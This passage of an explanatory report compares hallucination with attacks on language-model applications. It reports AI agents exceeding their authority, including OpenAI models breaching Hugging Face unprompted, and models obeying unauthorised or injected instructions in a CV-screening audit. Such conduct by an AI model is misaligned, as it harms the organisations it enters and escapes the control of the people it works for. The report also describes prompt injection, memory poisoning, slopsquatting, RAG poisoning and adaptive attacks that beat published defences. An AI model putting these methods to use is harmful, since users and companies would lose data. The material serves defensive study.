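In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot answered a customer's honest question with false information about refunds on bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The customer took legal action and won. According to Vissers, in *Real-world attacks on LLM applications*, the airline had to honour the policy its chatbot had made up. Vissers, who writes for a company that sells AI security products, calls the answer a hallucination by a language model. He offers no technical evidence, and an older scripted chatbot with a badly written answer could have done the same harm.

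Vissers also describes a chatbot at a Chevrolet dealership that customers manipulated into offering cars for one dollar. Both chatbots made promises their owners had never approved, so anyone who compared the transcripts with company policy would mark both answers wrong.

The causes were different. The dealership's chatbot named that price because customers were trying to make it do so, not because it lacked information about prices. A model with perfect knowledge of the price list might have given the same answer.

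The inputs also came about differently. Kalai and colleagues define a model's error rate over a distribution of prompts, in which common questions count for more than rare ones. The airline's customer asked about bereavement fares, as many travellers might, and developers could have included such questions in a test. The dealership's customers wrote their messages to make the chatbot fail, and such messages can work however rarely ordinary customers send them.

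Many hallucinations are hard to reproduce. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes models that give incompatible answers when repeatedly asked a factual question they can't answer, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday. But errors with a stable cause, such as a common misconception in the training text, can recur every time. An attacker has a reason to look for failures that repeat and can discard the rest.

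A hallucination first harms whoever happened to ask, and then perhaps the company. An attacker can choose the victim, and in the price list example would choose a company whose prices were worth knowing.

To prevent another wrong answer about bereavement fares, a company could give the chatbot the current policy, train it to express uncertainty, and check its answers against the policy. None of these measures would have stopped the assistant from sending out the price list, because it had the correct document and no facts were in doubt. To deal with that leak, the company needs to restrict which files the assistant can open and where it can send them, and to find out who wrote the email. A fix for an attack may also stop working, because an attacker who meets a new filter will look for another way in, whereas travellers won't rephrase their questions to get around a corrected policy page.

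### Average case and worst case

This difference in who chooses the input leads to two different measurements. Accuracy is an average over expected inputs:

accuracy = sum over all inputs x of (share of requests that are x) × (probability of a correct output for x)

Security depends on the worst result that an attacker can obtain within a stated budget B:

worst case at budget B = the greatest expected harm from any attack that costs no more than B

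The attacker's budget covers money, time and the number of attempts. Calling an application "secure" means little without specifying a budget, since an attacker with unlimited attempts and money will get into almost anything. A threat model should also state what the attacker knows about the defences.

Suppose one request in a million contains a certain combination of words that always makes the assistant send out a confidential file. A test with 10,000 ordinary requests would have about a 1 percent chance of including that combination even once, and the flaw would have no noticeable effect on measured accuracy. But an attacker who knows the combination can get the file every time.

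The same percentage can therefore mean very different things. An assistant with a 1 percent error rate makes about 100 errors in 10,000 ordinary requests. If the errors are independent, the total will usually be between 80 and 120. The errors are spread across different customers and subjects, and many are trivial.

Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 1 percent chance of success. The attacker needs only one success. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

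| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if each succeeds 1% of the time | The same if each succeeds 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A defence that makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed is a real improvement. But an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts is back to a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and sending another thousand emails costs very little.

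An attacker can also reuse an attack that works. If the attacker finds one on the hundredth attempt, it then works half the time, and nobody notices, the next 9,900 requests yield nearly 5,000 successes. The assistant with the 1 percent error rate made 100 errors over the same total of 10,000 requests.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Some applications always return the same output for the same input, so repeating a failed attack fails again. Weaknesses may also be concentrated in a few companies. Suppose the 1 percent success rate arises because one company in a hundred has set up its assistant badly and the others are immune. A hundred attempts against a single company then have a 1 percent chance of success instead of 63 percent. An attacker who doesn't care which company they breach can try a hundred companies once each, and again has about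 a 63 percent chance of success.

Attackers learn from failed attempts, so a later one may be much more likely to succeed than the first. But a company can limit the number of attempts. If it blocks a sender after ten suspicious messages, the first row of the table applies, at least until the attacker returns under another name. The 63 percent is best treated as an illustration of how quickly small chances add up, not as a prediction for any particular application.

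### The same request from two people

Measuring average and worst-case failures doesn't settle which instructions count as attacks. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), which audits a system in which a language model screens CVs, gives a good reason to classify instructions by their sender rather than their wording. In such a system, an HR administrator may be allowed to waive a job requirement for a candidate, while an ordinary recruiter may only assess candidates against it. The same request to waive the requirement and shortlist someone is then a valid exception if it comes from the administrator and an attack if it comes from the recruiter.

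A filter that reads only the request must treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. If it refuses every such request, it stops administrators from doing their jobs.

Roy and colleagues tested this with four open models and 56 synthetic CVs for 14 jobs. In one experiment, a user without permission asked the model to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. When the developer instructions contained only the hiring rule, the models complied 65 percent of the time. When the instructions prohibited all such changes, compliance fell to 6 percent. Compliance also fell to 6 percent when the instructions instead stated who could make changes and the surrounding software identified the user to the model. Marking the user's text throughout, so that the model could distinguish it from the developers' instructions, reduced compliance to about 1 percent.

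With permission rules and marking together, three of the four models carried out every authorised request, an advantage over the complete ban. The models seldom complied when users falsely claimed to be the administrator in the text of their request. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, never complied with an unauthorised or falsified request.

Candidates have no authority over the hiring rule, so any instruction in a CV is illegitimate, even if it is worded politely. Without protection, compliance with such instructions reached about 96 percent. The better protections brought it below 6 percent, but results varied considerably between models. Nemotron-3-Ultra, for example, kept following instructions in CVs after the researchers added a warning and marked the text.

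The audit also shows how an attack can leave a record that looks like an ordinary mistake. Roy and colleagues made 2,191 comparisons between a model's normal assessment and its assessment under attack. The attack reversed the decision in 93 of them, and in all 93 the stated justification had a new fault. In one case the model changed a qualification that the candidate lacked from "not met" to "met". A manager reading that record later would see a false statement about a CV and might well call it a hallucination. The record of an authorised waiver should instead show that the candidate lacks the qualification and that an administrator made an exception.

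These results come from particular attacks on artificial CVs. Roy and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers, who study the protections first. They also described permissions to the model in text, which explains why some unauthorised requests still got through. For actions with serious consequences, they want the surrounding software, not the model, to enforce permissions.

We also can't infer a person's intent from their authority. A recruiter may honestly but wrongly believe she can waive a requirement, and an administrator with the power to waive it may do so for a bribe. The application should refuse the recruiter but has no technical ground for refusing the administrator, whereas an investigator would fault the administrator and not the recruiter. Software can check permissions but not motives, so authority is the more useful test for designers.

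The audit found that all four models chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. If the order is random, this error makes screening less accurate but doesn't favour any particular candidate. A recruiter who controls the order could use the same error to help a friend, without writing any suspicious instructions.

### Planted memories and disobedient agents

Some agents store notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or instructions for later tasks. According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint planted false information in the memory of a travel assistant that used a separate browser tool. They built a web page that looked like an advisory on emergency bookings and contained text hidden from human readers. The browser tool passed all the text to the model, and the assistant saved the hidden part as a useful fact. When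 someone later asked for travel advice, the assistant recommended a fake provider.

ITPro reports that such a memory can surface months later. The attacker may be gone by then. The user asks an honest question and receives a plausible but false answer, as Air Canada's customer did. Nobody can tell from the conversation that an attack caused it.

The distinction still helps here, because training the assistant to admit doubt, the usual treatment for hallucination, does little if its own memory supports the false answer. Someone has to delete the entry, find out which page it came from and look for other entries from the same source. Tracing the source is possible only if the application recorded where each memory came from. Asking the same question several times may offer a weak clue, since an invented answer often changes and a planted one probably won't, but some ordinary errors are stable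 too. Forcepoint, which sells security products, proposes giving each memory a risk score before the assistant stores it, so that the application can reject or quarantine doubtful ones. Its demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often anyone carries it out.

Agents that exceed their authority on their own fit the distinction less well. In July 2026, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, the company that hosts the model collection mentioned earlier, with no outside attacker directing them. Like the email assistant's deletion of unanswered complaints, such conduct is neither a hallucination nor an attack by a person. But it affects the breached organisation as an attack would, because someone else's software has entered its systems without permission.

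Here the test of authority works better than the test of cause, because nobody entitled to grant access had granted it. The calculation for repeated attempts can also apply. An agent that keeps trying different ways to finish a task will eventually find one that rarely works, as a patient attacker would, and an average over ordinary requests gives little warning of this. It makes sense to handle such cases with security measures, chiefly limits on what an agent can reach, and to record that the agent's own behaviour was the cause. Without that record, investigators may spend days looking for an outside attacker.

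### Misinformation on a list of security risks

Many practitioners don't separate hallucination from security. The OWASP Foundation, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, lists both misinformation and prompt injection among its 2025 risks for language model applications. Vissers also discusses hallucinations alongside attacks, though he notes that hallucinations can do damage without an active adversary.

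Security teams have sensible reasons to include hallucination in their list of risks. An invented refund policy costs a company the same whether or not an attacker caused it, and staff can't tell the cause from the false answer alone. Security teams also often have the means to handle a serious false answer, such as a way to report incidents and the power to switch a system off. If they leave hallucination off their list, it may end up being nobody's responsibility.

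Listing errors and attacks together does harm when it leads to a combined score. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 requests, makes 100 factual errors and leaks one confidential price list. If the report counts these as 101 failures and the errors fall to 50 next month, it will show a large improvement, even if the leak is still open and an attacker has started using it daily. Separate figures would show that accuracy had improved and that the leak remained. They would also make it easier to assign the two problems to different people, since someone who can improve the document search may have no control over permissions.

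If separate teams handle attacks and hallucinations, they may build two sets of logs and checks where one would do, and they can pass a case such as the poisoned memory back and forth. The sensible compromise is to give staff a single place to report all false or harmful outputs, and to separate attacks from hallucinations once somebody has traced where the output came from.

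## Does a more accurate model make an application more secure?

Although attacks and hallucinations need different remedies, a more accurate model sometimes makes an application more secure, because attackers cannot exploit mistakes that the model no longer makes. But the usual remedy for hallucination is to give the model documents to consult, and outsiders can plant false ones among them. Better models have sometimes been easier to attack through prompt injection and sometimes harder.

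### Invented package names

A code assistant sometimes hallucinates a package and tells a developer to install it. Usually the installation fails and the developer loses a few minutes. But anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, the package indexes for Python and JavaScript. An attacker can ask the same assistant many programming questions, collect the names it invents, and publish malware under one of them. The next developer who follows that suggestion installs the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

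In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half the tasks were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and the researchers generated the rest from descriptions of widely used packages. They collected package names from the installation commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages were needed. They then checked every name against lists of PyPI and npm packages.

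Of the 2.23 million package names collected, 19.7 percent did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2 percent for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7 percent for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 percent.

Slopsquatting works only if a model invents the same package name again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. Forty-three percent of the names came back in all ten runs, and 39 percent never came back. An attacker can choose to register only the names that recur.

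*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the earlier study's questions to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, between 3.63 and 5.02 percent of the packages mentioned did not exist. DeepSeek's rate was 4.80 percent, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least among the leading ones. None of the five had a lower rate than GPT-4 Turbo had in the earlier study, although models had become much better at programming in the meantime.

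This comparison is rough. Churilov took package names from the code rather than asking the models to list them, and the five models include two smaller ones. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates look better than they are. Churilov also lowered his own first estimates by about a fifth, mainly because he had counted some correct code as wrong when programmers install a package under one name and load it under another.

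All five models invented the same 104 names. If the index lets an attacker register one of them, a single malicious package can reach users of every model in the study. Attackers seem to have made little use of this so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that at least one model had invented, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have reserved some of the names.

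Checking that a package exists before installing it isn't enough, because an attacker may have published it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a developer's own computer and used a classifier to flag doubtful package names. The classifier flagged 179 of 823 names, and about half of those 179 were already on PyPI with suspicious metadata. At least one of these packages appears to belong to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, so they can't all be counted as attacks.

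Greater accuracy would help against slopsquatting, because a model that never invented package names would leave attackers no invented names to register. But it would not have protected LiteLLM's users, who installed a real package under its correct name after an attacker had changed its contents.

### Retrieval and planted documents

Developers can make a model invent fewer package names by giving it real ones to choose from. Spracklen and colleagues built a searchable store from the 20,000 most popular Python packages and added the closest matches to each question. The share of invented names fell from 26.3 to 13.4 percent for CodeLlama and from 16.1 to 12.2 percent for DeepSeek Coder. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar improvement for Python, from 24.7 to 11.5 percent on average across the models tested.

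An attacker would have found it hard to get a package into that store, because it only included packages that were already popular. But many applications retrieve from places where outsiders can write more easily, such as a mailbox, a shared folder or the public web.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can add a few texts to a document store. The attacker chooses a question and the answer the application should give. The attack succeeds if the software retrieves the planted texts for that question and the model bases its answer on them. The researchers treated the search for suitable texts as an optimisation problem and solved it both for attackers who know the system's internals and for attackers who don't. With five planted texts per question in a store of millions of texts, the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time.

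The size of the document store offers little protection, because the software retrieves only the few documents closest to the question. A planted text therefore competes only with others on the same subject. If the company has written two paragraphs about refunds for opened headphones, the attacker's text has to rank above only those two paragraphs, even if the store contains millions of other documents.

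*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, a later attack that plants only one text per question. Succeeding with one text is harder because the application usually retrieves genuine ones alongside it, whereas five planted texts might fill all the space the application reserves for retrieved documents. CorruptRAG nevertheless outperformed earlier attacks on several sets of questions. It is also more realistic, since an outsider may have only one chance to add a document, and one document is easier to overlook.

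Zou and colleagues tried several defences and found them insufficient. *RevPRAG* (2024) proposes another, which looks for signs of poisoning in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. A company that rents a model usually can't see these numbers, so it would need the provider to run the check.

An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss such an attack, because the attack may change the answer to only one question. Work on accuracy can also make the attack more effective. To reduce hallucination, developers want a model to rely on the retrieved documents rather than on what it learned in training. A model that does this well will also repeat what a false document says.

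Retrieval is still useful, because an email assistant that never looked up the refund policy would make up many more rules. But developers have to consider who can write to each source the assistant searches. A stranger can add a refund rule by sending a message if the assistant searches the whole mailbox, but not if it takes its answers about refunds only from a policy folder that three employees can edit.

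### Why stronger models were easier to attack in 2024

With prompt injection, the attacker wants the model to follow an instruction, so a model's general capability (how well it completes tasks of many kinds) may matter more than its knowledge of facts. *AgentDojo* (2024) is a test environment with 97 realistic tasks for agents and 629 security test cases. Among the models of that time, those that completed more of the ordinary tasks also tended to be easier to attack. Part of the reason was that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried. An attack succeeds only if the model does two things:

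attack success rate = (chance that the model follows the injected text) × (chance that it then completes the attacker's task)

Suppose a weak model follows injected text 80 percent of the time but completes the attacker's task, such as stealing a company's data, in only 20 percent of those cases. The attack succeeds 16 percent of the time. A stronger model might follow the text only 50 percent of the time but complete the task in 90 percent of those cases, so the attack would succeed 45 percent of the time. The company is therefore more likely to lose data with the stronger model, even though that model is harder to deceive.

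The AgentDojo result is now mainly of historical interest. It came from tests of older models, using attacks and defences that the paper describes as relatively simple. Developers have since trained their models specifically to resist injection.

### Published rates for models of 2025 and 2026

Developers report tests of a new model in a document called a system card, and several now include attack success rates for indirect prompt injection. Many of the attacks used in these tests come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in one contest, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

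Gray Swan's attacks appear in the most recent results for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's comparison of its own models with competitors' models. The benchmark in that comparison contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for a different set of 1,810 attacks. It also reports OpenAI's own test, in which an automated attacker named GPT-Red produces the injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the corresponding figures for three earlier models.

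Anthropic also tests agents that operate a web browser or another graphical interface. It published browser results for its 2025 models, and VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cover later models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an older Gray Swan test. Fewer figures are available for Google's models. SecurityWeek reports Google's own research on Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard of results collected elsewhere, includes Gemini 3.1 Pro.

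In the table, "safeguards" are filters and other protections that the developer adds around the model. A dash means the source gives no setting. Rates from different rows are not comparable because the attacks, tasks and number of attempts differ.

| Test and who ran or published it | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1,130 attacks; published by Anthropic, 2026 | Up to 15 | – | Claude Opus 5: 2.0%; Mythos 5: 2.6%; Opus 4.8: 5.5%; Sonnet 5: 5.9%; Meta's Muse Spark: 16.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0%; GPT-5.5: 20.8% | Schneier on Security |
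| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks; published by OpenAI, 2026 | Up to 15 | On for Astra; – for Sol | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, attacks by GPT-Red, 2026 | Average per attack | – | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77%; Terra: 3.32%; Luna: 2.94% | OpenAI; TechRepublic |
| Anthropic, browser agent, May 2026 | Average per attempt | Off, then on | Opus 4.8: 31.5%, then 0.5% | VentureBeat |
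| Anthropic, browser agent, 129 scenarios, July 2026 | – | – | Opus 5: 0% | The Decoder |
| Anthropic, graphical interface, February 2026 | 1 | Off | Opus 4.6: 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| The same test | Up to 200 | Off, then on | Opus 4.6: 78.6%, then 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Anthropic, browser agent, 2025 | 100 per environment; average over attacks | Off, then on | Opus 4.5: 8.0%, then 1.4%; Haiku 4.5: 12.0%, then 2.4%; Sonnet 4.5: 13.8%, then 1.9%; Sonnet 4: 13.8%, then 2.0% | Anthropic |
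| Gray Swan, older test, 2025 | 1; 10; 100 | – | Opus 4.5: 4.7%; 33.6%; 63.0% | The Decoder |
| LivePI, May 2026 | – | – | Opus 4.6: 10.7%; Kimi K2.5: 16.6%; GPT-5.3-Codex: 27.2%; GLM-5: 27.8%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 29.6% | Wizwand |
| Google, email scenario, 2025 | Repeated, improving on earlier attempts | – | Gemini 2.0: 99.8%; Gemini 2.5: 53.6% | SecurityWeek |

The rates in these rows should not be compared with each other. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0 percent in one test and 27.0 percent in another, even though both use Gray Swan's attacks and allow 15 attempts. Astra's 8.5 percent and Opus 5's 2.0 percent therefore don't show that one is four times as safe as the other.

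The setting matters just as much. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 without safeguards withstood all 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, attacks on the same model succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases when the attacker had 200 attempts. The model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in both settings, and only the kind of work it was doing and the way the attack reached it differed.

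The figures for repeated attempts also fit the earlier point about independence. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The actual success rate after 100 attempts was 63 percent, which suggests that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others.

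Most of these numbers come from companies that sell the models, and those companies choose which tests to publish. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol failed in a fifth or more of cases on Gray Swan's attacks. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the chance that a customer will suffer a breach.

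### General capability or training against attacks?

Models have become much more capable since 2024, and much more resistant to injection. A more capable model may be better at recognizing that an instruction in an email didn't come from its user. But developers also train new models against attacks, so comparing an old model with a new one doesn't separate the effect of capability from the effect of that training.

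Google's work separates security from accuracy better than most. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to generate prompt injections, then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. This lowered the attack success rate without significantly affecting performance on normal tasks, which would be difficult if resistance to attack simply followed from general performance. The fall in attack success rate from 99.8 to 53.6 percent between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 is weaker evidence, because Gemini 2.5 was also a generally better model.

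Comparisons among Anthropic's models suggest the same conclusion. Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, but without safeguards both had a 13.8 percent attack success rate in the browser test. Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, did slightly better than either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. To assess Fable 5's resistance to attack, Anthropic tested its sister model, Mythos 5, and reported the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Opus 5 then did slightly better, at 2.0 percent against 2.6 percent, though a difference that small could easily be due to the choice of attacks.

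Test results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family conflict. Sol, the most capable of the three models, was the easiest to attack on OpenAI's own test but the most resistant on Gray Swan's benchmark. Two people who each looked at only one of these tests could confidently draw opposite conclusions about whether more capable models are more secure.

OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to adversarial training, in which GPT-Red attacks the model and developers train it to resist. From Sol to Astra, the success rate of GPT-Red's attacks fell by about 94 percent, but the success rate of Gray Swan's attacks fell by only about two thirds. One likely explanation is that Astra was trained against attacks similar to those in OpenAI's test. When OpenAI tested jailbreaks, it took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training, but it doesn't mention doing so for injections. The Gray Swan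 result is probably the better guide to how well Astra would resist an unfamiliar attacker, although it reflects safeguards as well as training.

Astra also made fewer factual errors than Sol when OpenAI tested them on conversations in which users had reported a mistake. OpenAI lists these results separately from the injection results. Both scores improved in the same release, but this doesn't show that one improvement caused the other.

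The safeguards provide the clearest evidence that security can change independently of accuracy. When Anthropic switched them on for Opus 4.8's browser agent, the attack success rate fell from 31.5 to 0.5 percent with the same model. Deliberate work against attacks seems to explain more of the recent progress than general capability does. Capability may still contribute, since a model that can't follow a complicated email thread will struggle to tell who is asking for what.

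### What an accuracy score tells a buyer

An accuracy score measures how often a model answered a particular set of questions correctly. It also partly measures security if an attacker can exploit the errors it counts, such as invented package names. But a general programming score may not count those errors. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder on answers with the invented packages removed. The share of package names that were invented fell from 16.1 to 2.7 percent, but the model's score on a standard programming test fell from 51.4 to 25.3 percent. A buyer who chose between the two versions by programming score would take the original, which invents package names about six times as often.

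A model's score also doesn't reflect what the buyer's company decides, such as which mailboxes the application can read and whether it can send replies. A secure design may lower the application's score, because an agent with fewer permissions completes fewer tasks.

A buyer should therefore ask for attack results separately from accuracy scores, for the exact version being sold and for tasks similar to the buyer's own. The results should state the number of attempts and whether the safeguards used in the test come with the product. A company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 4.8 without Anthropic's safeguards should plan for an attack success rate nearer 31.5 percent than 0.5 percent.

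## Which defences work, and how far do they hold?

A company can defend a language model application in three ways. It can mark outside text or train the model so that the model is less likely to treat an email as an order. It can add filters that look for attacks and block them. Or it can limit what the application is able to do, so that the model can do little damage when it follows the wrong instructions. The first two methods often stop nearly every attack in their developers' own tests, but many such defences failed when researchers designed attacks specifically against them. Limits on actions have held up better, though they take away functions that users want.

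### Marking untrusted text

The model receives instructions and outside text as one sequence, so one remedy is to label the outside text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) described Microsoft's version, in which software alters outside text before the model receives it. The developer instructions explain the alteration and tell the model not to obey anything in the altered text.

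Hines and colleagues tried three ways of altering the text. Delimiting puts a marker before and after it, and datamarking puts one between every word and the next. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a standard computer code that capable models can read directly.

Researchers tested spotlighting on 1,000 artificial documents, each containing an attack that tried to make the model return a single keyword instead of doing its task. Without protection, 50 to 60 percent of the attacks succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo when it summarised the documents. Of the three forms of spotlighting, delimiting roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1 percent, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not measurably worsen performance on ordinary tasks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at them, so the researchers recommended encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4.

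These attacks were all variations on one simple request, and none was designed to get around the defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) later found that spotlighting works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected text, and predicted that it would protect less well in some languages. The marks apparently help less by showing the model where the text came from.

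### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, with the provider's rules at the top and text from tools and documents at the bottom. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces this method to Wallace and others, who in 2024 trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels of instruction. The 2026 paper extends the ranking to five levels and treats a violation at the top as more serious than one at the bottom.

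*IH-Benchmark* (2026) measures which instruction a model follows when two conflict, whereas ordinary tests of instruction following measure whether it does what an instruction says. On this view, prompt injection, the theft of developer instructions and jailbreaks can all be cases of a model giving priority to the wrong instruction.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a ranking of instructions that puts the developer's rules above the user's requests. But *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several recent evaluations in which commercial models did not reliably follow such a ranking, and sometimes gave a user's request more weight than the developer's rule. These failures are unsurprising because the models learned the ranking from examples and no code enforces it.

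Two other defences, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, train the model on a narrower distinction, between instructions and data. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that such training improves measured resistance but can't provide a formal guarantee. A good score on one test also may not carry over to another. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo, the test environment described earlier, and on a new set of less predictable tasks. Attacks against Meta SecAlign succeeded 1.9 percent of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0 percent of the time on the new tasks. The share of ordinary tasks it completed while under attack fell from about 80 to 53.4 percent.

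### Filters

A filter is usually a separate, smaller model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, before the main model reads it or after it answers. If the filter flags the text, the application returns a standard refusal. Companies like filters because they can add one without changing the main model.

EchoLeak got past such a filter because the attacker's email resembled ordinary business correspondence. A request to delete a file or forward a document is normal in one email and an attack in another, so any filter strict enough to stop every attack would also stop a lot of legitimate mail.

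Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", distrusts products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks. He writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that 95 percent is "very much a failing grade" in web application security. An attacker can keep sending messages until one gets through. But most of the injections that Google found on public web pages were crude, and a filter that stops those is worth its modest cost.

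Some detectors depend on information the attacker supposedly lacks. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word and the suspect text, and checks whether the model still repeats the word. If it doesn't, the text has probably diverted the model from its task. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls anyway, the outside text must have prompted them.

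### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat the specific defence being tested. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and used four kinds of attacker: a method that calculated its changes from the model's internal numbers, a language model trained with rewards for successful attacks, an automated search that kept the most promising of many candidates and varied them, and a crowd of people competing for prizes.

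Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The last column of the table gives the earlier results that Nasr and colleagues discuss individually. They obtained the earlier figures for spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, by running AgentDojo's fixed attacks themselves.

| Defence | How it works | Automated attacker | Attack success rate | Earlier result |
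|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text | Search | Over 95% | As low as 1% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Search | Over 95% | As low as 1% |
| RPO | Adds protective instructions against jailbreaks | Learned from rewards; used internal numbers | 98%; 96% | – |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Learned from rewards | 100% | – |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate data | Learned from rewards | 100% | – |
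| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to separate data | Search | 96% | 2% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filter | Search | Over 90% | – |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Search | Over 90% | – |
| Model Armor (Google) | Filter | Search | Over 90% | – |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search | 71% | – |
| Data Sentinel | Secret word | Learned from rewards | Bypassed in every case | Almost no missed attacks |
| MELON | Second run | Search | 76%; 95% with full knowledge of the defence | – |

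More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and they beat all 40 challenges. Both the participants and the automated search attempted a selection of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 percent of these, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Individual attempts often failed, however. In one scenario, 11.1 percent of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without the MELON defence and 0.4 percent succeeded with it. At the lower rate, an attacker needs about 250 messages for each success, so the defence is useful if the company notices the attack within the first few dozen. In another scenario, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with the PromptGuard filter (23.8 percent) than without it (9.3 percent). The difference probably reflects who was attacking and what they had already learned, since it is hard to see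 how a filter would make a model easier to attack.

The automated attackers also had advantages over a stranger who can only send emails. The search received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, and Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they were testing whether the defences could be beaten, not how much computation that would take. A real attacker may get no feedback from the victim's system, although one who obtains the same filter can practise on it privately. The rates also come from different tests, so PIGuard's 71 percent doesn't establish that it is the best of the four filters.

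Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful as a limited part of a larger defence. They think only one training method has produced meaningful resistance in the past. Developers of image recognition models generated new attacks against the model throughout its training instead of using a fixed collection. OpenAI later trained Astra against GPT-Red in a similar way, though some of Gray Swan's attacks still succeeded.

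None of the 12 defences limits what an agent can do after an attack has deceived the model. The researchers who broke these defences didn't include CaMeL in their tests, a defence that does set such limits and that five of them had helped to develop.

### CaMeL, step by step

A deterministic safeguard is a limit enforced by ordinary code, so it holds whatever the model outputs. It fits David C's advice to design systems assuming that the model can be confused. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds a whole agent around such safeguards.

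CaMeL extends an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, the dual LLM pattern (LLM stands for large language model). One model, the privileged model, takes the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the new system with a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

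1. The privileged model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The program fetches the last email, has someone's address extracted from it, and sends a reminder to that address.
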